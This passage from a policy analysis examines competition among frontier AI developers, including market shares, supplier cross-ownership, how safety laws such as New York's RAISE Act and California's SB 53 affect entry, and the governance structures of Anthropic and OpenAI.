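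Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a natural monopoly. In the Cournot example, a single firm would have the lowest total cost, as Vipra and Korinek's argument implies, yet five firms survive. The number of surviving firms matters more for regulation than whether the market is called a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek wanted governments to consider regulating the leading firms somewhat like utilities, while Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now.

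### Market shares and spending in 2026

Two companies lead by revenue. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* estimates that Anthropic earned 31.4 per cent of worldwide revenue from large language models in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI 29.0, Google 12.1 and Microsoft 7.2. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up companies' squared shares, is about 2,075 for the named companies. Counterpoint's estimate implies that Anthropic's revenue was $6.5 billion, but the company's own accounts imply about $4.7 billion. Using the lower figure puts OpenAI first and lowers the index to roughly 1,920.

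ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the AI assistant market at the end of May, compared with 27.7 per cent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 per cent for Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Counts of users by company look more even. Counterpoint Research estimated that Meta had 1.2 billion monthly users in April, and OpenAI and Google a billion each. But many people use several services, and Meta earns very little from these users.

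| What the index counts | Index | Largest share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | – | Akimitsu |
| Use through the OpenRouter service, 2026 | about 1,150 | 19% | Akimitsu |
| Monthly users by company, April 2026 | at least 1,630 | Meta, 25% | calculated from Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | at least 2,075 | Anthropic, 31% | calculated from Counterpoint Research |
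| AI assistants, May 2026 | at least 3,030 | ChatGPT, 46% | calculated from Tech Newsday |

The calculated figures are minimums because they leave out the smallest companies. The market looks open in some rows of the table and closed in others, depending on the measure. Revenue seems the most useful measure for predicting who can pay for the next training run, while counting releases gives a minor model the same weight as a leading one.

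The market for language-model services has become less concentrated since 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts its concentration index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. The paper classes the later figure as "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 US merger guidelines. But *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that the agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 in 2023, which the 2026 figure exceeds.

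The cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for compute in 2026 at about $50 billion. Revenue has recently risen even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies' combined annual rate went from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. In the Cournot model, this means M has been growing faster than F. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear which would grow faster. Epoch AI expects revenue growth to slow as the companies get larger, and a developer that has signed contracts for years of compute can't cut its costs to match.

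A rich newcomer could still find computing power to bid for, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. China already has many developers. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, and American organisations released 68. But Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. DeepSeek had 145 million monthly users in April but only 0.2 per cent of first-quarter revenue. Revenue understates the influence of open-weight models, because anyone can run a copy without paying the developer, and because these models limit what American companies can charge. But a developer with little revenue has less money for its next model, unless a parent company or a government pays.

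Without special rules, a reasonable baseline is three to six developers competing at the frontier, with cheaper followers about half a year behind. A compounding lead could reduce the number at the frontier to one or two.

### Rivals with the same suppliers and shareholders

Even six developers may be less independent than they look. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it, own part of it and buy its products. It warned investors that these suppliers might put their own needs first and learn about its plans from its orders, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The contracts are hard to leave because Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's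 IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. By contrast, Anthropic's own customers can mostly reduce their use or leave at short notice.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. Afterwards Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google 13.4 per cent (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). These shares carry a claim on profits but no vote on general matters.

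Some suppliers of computing equipment fund Anthropic, which spends part of the money on their equipment. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and use of AMD's chips reached agreed milestones. Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it pay the rent on computing equipment that Broadcom supplies. The loans carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. With yearly compounding, each $1 billion borrowed would grow to about $1.54 billion after five years.

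OpenAI has similar ties, some with the same companies. It owes Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030, The Decoder reports. In October 2024 it insisted that its new investors, including Nvidia, not invest in rival developers, yet Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic two years later. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have now all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading independent developers.

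These holdings can weaken competition. When a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but gains a little through its stake in Anthropic, and perhaps more by renting out the computers that run Claude. The same interests give Google a reason not to cut Anthropic off. Goldstein and Salib respond reasonably to the claim that the developers are effectively subsidiaries, pointing out that no large technology company owns or controls OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

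A supplier without voting rights can still have a lot of power if its customer runs short of money. Anthropic's contracts specify when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. If AI revenue fell sharply, suppliers could decide whether to extend credit, take back capacity or ask for new rights in return for giving the company more time to pay. Zinner cautions that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

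The ties also extend well beyond the two leaders. Cen and colleagues counted relationships among 1,204 organisations involved with AI models and found that the best-connected tenth held about 85 per cent of them. Concentration on this measure was rising up to June 2026. They counted each relationship equally, however much money it involved, and think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

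A developer can reduce its dependence on other companies through *vertical integration*, owning or running several stages of production. Google has gone furthest, with its own chips, data centres, models and consumer products. Korinek and Vipra note that integration can lower prices by removing the separate profit margin at each stage, but it also lets a company deny its rivals chips or access to customers. Anthropic has written software that moves work between four makes of chip, and has begun to lease data centres through its own partners, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years, which few newcomers could afford. Broadcom was Anthropic's largest source of infrastructure financing in 2026, followed by Google and Amazon.

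## When safety rules protect large companies from rivals

Perhaps three to six developers can afford to compete at the frontier even without special rules, so a law that drove out one or two would matter a great deal. Critics of AI regulation predict that safety laws will drive developers out, and some suspect that the largest companies support such laws for that reason.

A law can shut out rivals in at least four ways, each with a different remedy. Complying may cost a small company as much as a large one. An official who can grant or refuse a licence may favour *incumbents*, the firms already established in a market. Incumbents may also write the standards that newcomers have to meet. And a regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call *regulatory capture*.

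### Adding a compliance cost to the entry model

In the Cournot model, each of n firms earns M/(n + 1)² before paying its fixed cost F, where M measures the size of the market. Suppose a law makes each firm also pay a compliance cost C for lawyers, tests and reports, however much it sells. The market then supports the largest whole number of firms for which M/(n + 1)² is at least F + C. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the frontier market from the earlier example with a much smaller one, such as AI tools for reading X-rays.

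| Market | Compliance cost C | Firms that survive | Profit per firm | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (M = $400bn, F = $10bn) | none | 5 | $1.1bn | 2,000 |
| Frontier | $1bn | 5 | $0.1bn | 2,000 |
| Small (M = $2bn, F = $50m) | none | 5 | $5.6m | 2,000 |
| Small | $50m | 3 | $25m | 3,333 |

A $1 billion compliance cost leaves all five frontier developers in business, but a cost of $1.2 billion would push one out. In the small market, a cost twenty times smaller removes two of the five firms. The effect depends on the size of C relative to F. Ignoring rounding to whole firms, n + 1 is proportional to 1/√(1 + C/F), so a compliance cost of a tenth of F lowers it by about 5 per cent and one equal to F lowers it by 29 per cent.

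Each of the three survivors in the small market pays $50 million under the law but still earns more profit than it would without it, because two rivals have left and prices have risen. A company that expects to survive therefore has a reason to support an expensive rule. Buyers lose about $132 million while the industry's combined profit rises by $47 million, so the law is worth having only if it prevents at least $85 million of harm.

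Paperwork alone is unlikely to cost a frontier developer $1 billion, and lost sales are a bigger threat. A rule that delayed releases or banned profitable uses would reduce M, and in this example a fall of slightly more than 10 per cent would remove the fifth developer.

### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, makes few concessions to small companies. It covers any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the company is based. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger, so a small firm could face a fine bigger than its annual sales.

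Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by about a third over the next year. New app launches fell by 47 per cent. The researchers' explanation, much like the entry model, is that developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost, and the GDPR raised costs while limiting what developers could earn from personal data. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

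The missing apps included some that would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, because developers could not tell in advance which would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32 per cent in the long run, not counting any gains in privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps. In December 2017 it announced a purge of outdated apps, and more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day over a month before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store did not fall in the same way. This is a strong objection to the figure for apps leaving the market, but a weaker one to the figure for new arrivals. Janßen and colleagues found that new arrivals also fell by about half on Apple's store,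 which Google's purge cannot explain. But new arrivals had begun to fall before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating it, or the decline may have had another cause. It is hard to tell which, because the law reaches worldwide and leaves few unaffected apps for comparison.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied a different way that regulation can concentrate a market. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing to be a French user, and recorded which outside companies supplied each site with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' links to these suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, so an index of concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Three-quarters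 of the drop in links came within two days of the GDPR deadline, which makes another cause unlikely.

By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before. Regulators fined no one in this industry until late 2020, and websites may have relaxed once they saw that. The study therefore shows how companies react to the threat of enforcement, but not what years of strict enforcement would do.

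Neither result is good evidence about the number of frontier developers. Legal advice and a data protection officer can cost more than a small app but are a minor expense beside a $10 billion training budget. The findings are more relevant to the many companies that build applications on other firms' models. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* predicts that treating personal data as its user's property would raise costs for AI developers too.

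The websites' behaviour also points to a problem that exempting small developers wouldn't solve. A bank that could be liable for its chatbot's mistakes may prefer to buy from a developer with a large legal department and a long compliance record. The law could then concentrate the market by making customers more cautious, even if it imposed no costs on small developers.

### How thresholds spare small companies

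Legislators can exempt companies or models below a certain size. The EU's AI Act measures size mainly by training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the European Commission can also designate models below that line. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). California's frontier AI act, SB 53, sets thresholds for both compute and revenue, and most of its duties apply only to companies that exceed both, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

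| Law | Who it covers | Who has the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | developers of general-purpose models | models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | models above 10²⁶ operations | developers with yearly revenue above $500m | in force since January 2026 |
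| New York's RAISE Act | models above 10²⁶ operations | developers with yearly revenue above $500m | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | models above 10²⁶ operations | revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn over three years | before Congress |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Those rules apply to many ordinary businesses, so they resemble the GDPR more than the Act's duties on frontier models do.

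New York eased its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum for a first violation equals about sixteen minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The amendments also defined a large developer by revenue instead of compute.

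Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But it doesn't need a full risk framework, and the act's fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. Universities doing academic research are exempt. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

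A revenue threshold protects new companies well but is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers would have lighter duties than an established firm, even if its model were more capable. The FRONTIER Act is meant to correct this by also counting spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, its middle tier covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million, which would still exclude the laboratory without customers.

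Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. If Goldstein and Salib are right that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵. The newer model would be far below the American threshold but just above the European one. California's technology department recommends changes to the definitions each year, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes, but the legislature has to adopt them.

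Mehta proposes a measure that accounts for how a company uses a model as well as how it trained the model. A regulator would multiply training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations that scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach would count as 5 × 10²⁵. This would reduce the burden on a laboratory that kept a powerful model isolated. It would also give officials and developers more to argue about, because autonomy is harder to measure than compute.

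New York's law also requires large developers to disclose some of their owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, while a listed one must name only owners of at least half. Anthropic, now a listed company, would probably have nobody to name, although Amazon and Google each own more than an eighth of it. Neither kind of company has to state in the filing who holds the votes or appoints the directors.

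### Who writes the rules

According to the RAISE Act's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The act makes these frameworks compulsory for large developers and requires each to describe how it incorporates "industry consensus best practices". Incumbents have to change little, because they helped create the consensus and already follow much of it. A newcomer has to catch up, but it can copy a lot from the frameworks that the act requires its rivals to publish.

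Using incumbents' practices as the legal standard may harm safety more than it harms competition. If most developers test a model for two weeks before release, a rule based on common practice gives them no reason to test for four. Independent experts and a regulator with its own technical staff could set a higher standard, but legislators often lack that expertise. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* summarises Adam Thierer's argument that legislators turn to the firms they are trying to regulate, which end up writing the rules.

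Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as well as rules that keep out rivals. New York's amendments lowered fines, which would suit a large developer, but they also added a revenue test that helps small ones, so they do not look like an attempt to protect incumbents. They are consistent with both successful lobbying for a weaker law and the governor's stated wish for a clearer one. The act requires large developers to fund the office that supervises them. Because they cannot refuse to pay, they have less influence over the office than they would if funding were voluntary.

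Not all AI companies want regulation. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

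### One national rule or many state rules

Federal law can override state law, which is called *pre-emption*. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Neither is a statute, and as of late November Congress had not passed one that overrides California's or New York's law.

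The FRONTIER Act would, if passed, stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and the House sent it to committee, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override state rules only where they are weaker. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the prospects for that version.

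A single national rule helps small companies more than large ones, because each additional state law adds a fixed cost. If five states each imposed a different duty costing $10 million, firms in the table's small market would face the full $50 million. Floor pre-emption would leave some of that burden in place, but several states could still act if the national regulator were captured or a president told it to stop enforcing the law.

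How much protection the federal law offers in exchange for limiting state laws also matters. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year limit on state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption.

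### The argument over licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards.

Tim Wu, who had worked on competition policy in the Biden administration, warned that the strictest AI regulation would leave only companies such as Google, Microsoft and their closest partners in the market, and suggested that this might be why these companies supported it. Axios reported that Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others also objected to the milder reporting duties in President Biden's executive order on AI, saying that these would threaten innovation. Meta was a large company, but it published its model weights and stood to lose from rules that made this harder. By May 2025 Altman was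 telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

A company can support a sound rule for selfish reasons, so Wu's suspicion about motives doesn't settle whether licensing is a good idea. The stronger objection is that the regulator's discretion to refuse a licence can deter newcomers at the frontier even if applying is free. Suppose four developers have licences, and a fifth must spend $10 billion on training before it learns whether the regulator will approve its model. It would earn $11.1 billion with approval, but if it sees a one-in-five chance of refusal, it expects to earn only $8.9 billion, less than it would spend, and stays out. The risk has the same effect as adding $2.5 billion to its costs, far more than the compliance bill that left the number of frontier firms at five.

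A regulator could remove much of this risk by applying published criteria and deciding before the company spends the money. But early approval can cover only a developer's security and testing plans, not the model's abilities, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Discretion is also politically dangerous, because a president who controlled the licensing agency could reward loyal companies and shut out the rest.

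The leading federal proposals of 2026 would not require developers to get a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers above the spending and revenue thresholds would register with the government, and officials would license the independent organisations that assess the largest of them. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs before operating frontier models in the state, but they do not have to pass a safety test to file. Registration could become more demanding, because the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules.

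Mehta argues for concentrating supervision on a few companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators placed the strictest requirements on banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Mehta would do the same for AI laboratories whose failure or compromise would have wide effects, judging them by their capabilities, their compute and how many other systems depend on them. Smaller developers and open-source projects would avoid the heaviest duties. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, because the US agencies involved have no legal power to require reports.

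Supervising a few companies closely has practical advantages. An agency with 200 inspectors could assign 40 to each of five developers but only one to each of 200. It could also compare developers and notice dangers they share. For instance, a trick that bypasses the safeguards on one laboratory's AI agents may also work on similar agents at laboratories that haven't yet discovered it.

Banking also shows some weaknesses of this approach. US rules for designating important financial institutions became stricter in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that. Cautious customers might also treat designation as a seal of approval and choose the largest developers, much as the GDPR drew websites to Google.

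The need for close supervision justifies strict duties for every developer above a threshold, but not a cap on their number. The cost of training already keeps that number small. A sixth company that could raise the money and meet the safety requirements would add little to an agency's workload.

Supervising only the developers above the threshold may control a dangerous ability for little more than half a year, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. Controlling it for longer would mean extending the rules to smaller developers, for whom compliance could cost as much as building the model. Losing two small firms out of five might be acceptable if it kept people from getting help with biological weapons, but it would be harder to justify for preventing errors that customers can easily spot and correct.

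## Corporate charters, trusts and founder votes

New York's frontier AI law requires large developers to name some of their owners, but not the people who hold the votes or choose the directors. Company law largely lets founders and investors decide who has those powers, and they record their decisions in a *charter*, the document that creates a corporation and defines the rights of its shares. At several leading AI companies, the charter lets a few founders keep control after selling most of the stock. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given power to bodies meant to protect a public purpose.

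### Separating money from control

Founders most often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. If each founder share carries k votes and every other share carries one, founders can outvote everyone else with just over 1/(k + 1) of the stock. With ten votes per share, 9.1 per cent is enough. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades.

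A *nonprofit parent*, such as OpenAI's, is a charity that controls a business. It has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose.

A *purpose trust* holds property to advance a stated purpose rather than to enrich named people. If the property is a share that elects directors, trustees with no money at stake can decide who runs a company. Anthropic has such a trust. Trusts have controlled newspapers for longer. For example, a family trust elects most of the New York Times Company's board, although the family also owns stock.

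A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This status affects what directors may consider but not who appoints them, so companies often combine it with one of the other three devices.

### Who can enforce a public purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the purpose named in the charter. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies this duty as long as at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision. Under that standard, a board could probably defend either releasing a risky model or holding it back.

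Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the public purpose against other interests. They need to own 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic would cost about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected before its shares went on sale, so the $2 million threshold applies. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A person harmed by one of Anthropic's models might have other legal claims, but can't sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

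Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but does not routinely supervise how a public benefit corporation balances profit with its other obligations. Attorneys general do supervise charities on the public's behalf, because a charity's assets are dedicated to a public purpose. OpenAI began as a charity, so it had to negotiate its restructuring with two attorneys general, while Anthropic could write its charter with its investors.

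Delaware also requires a report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its purpose, and Anthropic has promised to publish one every year. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic chose the headings and assessed its own progress, since the law doesn't require an outside auditor.

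Shareholders can also abandon a public purpose. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to give up its benefit status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its voting stock, unless its charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, a Nevada benefit corporation, dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its initial public offering, calls the company's governance structure "novel". The charter divides profits, general votes and the choice of directors among five classes of common stock.

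| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders | yes | one per share, but at most 49.9% in total |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | yes | none, except where the law requires |
| F | a company owned by seven founders | none | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | elects four of the seven directors |
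| E | employees other than the founders | none | a few specified matters |

The Class F share is unusual because it carries a fixed percentage of the vote, however much stock Anthropic issues. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, which comes to a little under a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. With ordinary ten-vote shares, they could eventually lose their majority by selling and donating stock, but Class F lets them keep it even if their combined stake falls to about 2 per cent. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders in September 2026 to approve founder control.

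The seven founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Any four of them decide how to cast the Class F votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. So if 60 per cent of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60 per cent of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. Public investors would then decide the result, but this should be rare, because seven people voting yes or no can't tie unless someone abstains, though six could if one founder left.

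The founders' majority elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, though according to Zinner one of those four elections needs additional approval. A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, so by Means's test the trust controls the company.

But the trustees' power is indirect. According to the registration statement, they have no authority over strategy or daily management, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. The prospectus also doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

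The trust has also been slow to use the power it does have. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, able to break most ties. The trust gave up its majority for those months by leaving the seat empty, though the directors might not vote in blocs.

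### Who can overrule the trust

The trust has five trustees when full. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and they choose new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board that includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors to do the committee's work, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls.

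The founders helped select the first trustees. The four serving in late October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That seems fair, and it matters because the trustees must judge whether the directors they appoint understand the dangers of the company's models.

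How secure the trust's power is depends on who can change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original safeguard for investors, which let a supermajority of stockholders override the trustees. The required majority was to rise as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust. Investors could more easily accept an untested body that they could remove if it failed.

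The charter in force before the IPO contained no such override. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the investors' power must come from the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October, so outsiders could not check the size of the supermajority or whether a separate voting agreement limited the trust's choice of directors.

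Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. An outside investor who wanted to abolish the trust would probably have to win over the founders or wait for them to leave. Requiring employees' support stops the founders from acting alone, but employees depend on the founders for their jobs and may well share their views.

The trust gets advance notice of some important decisions. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust could then act through its directors before the change became irreversible.

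### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members of its holding company for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders can keep the same power as others leave. If only three are left, two of them can direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need up to three years to replace the directors Class A elects, and the trust would still elect most of the board. The trust's share does not expire. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could appoint directors with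 a very different idea of the public benefit.

This succession plan moves power from people who know the technology well to trustees who may not. It also ends the founders' power to outvote other shareholders, which would otherwise pass to the founders who stayed longest.

### What the public bought

The day before it set its price, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Because demand was strong, it raised both numbers, selling 980 million shares at $83, of which about 24 million came from existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had also used their option to buy 147 million more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion.

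The buyers paid about $93.5 billion for six or seven per cent of Anthropic. Each share carries one vote and a right to part of any profits the company distributes, but Anthropic warned buyers in the registration statement that they generally wouldn't be able to affect any shareholder vote or the election of directors. After fees, the company expected to keep about $117 billion from this offering and the private sale to chip and cloud companies.

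Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth $70 billion at the offering price. The fund directs some of Anthropic's economic value to a public purpose but has no say in how the company behaves.

Investors had reasons to accept these terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

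### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. It had the legal right to do so, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

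A law firm's review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about safety. The crisis therefore tested whether a nonprofit board could replace the head of a frontier developer, which this one failed to do, but not whether a board could stop a dangerous model. The directors controlled the company in Means's sense, but the people who could train and run its models were ready to move to a company with plenty of compute. This gave them the same advantage over the board that Hart's mine manager had over the power plant that bought the mine.

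OpenAI's directors could have prepared better. They gave employees little explanation, and many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. A board with a clear, documented safety reason might have kept more of the staff's support. Still, employees with large shareholdings have a financial reason to resist any order that would reduce their company's value. The same is true at Anthropic, where the founders would need employees' votes to overrule the trust.

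### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit own stock and run charitable programmes but no longer control the business. Former employees, charities and others objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

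The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of it, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

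- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
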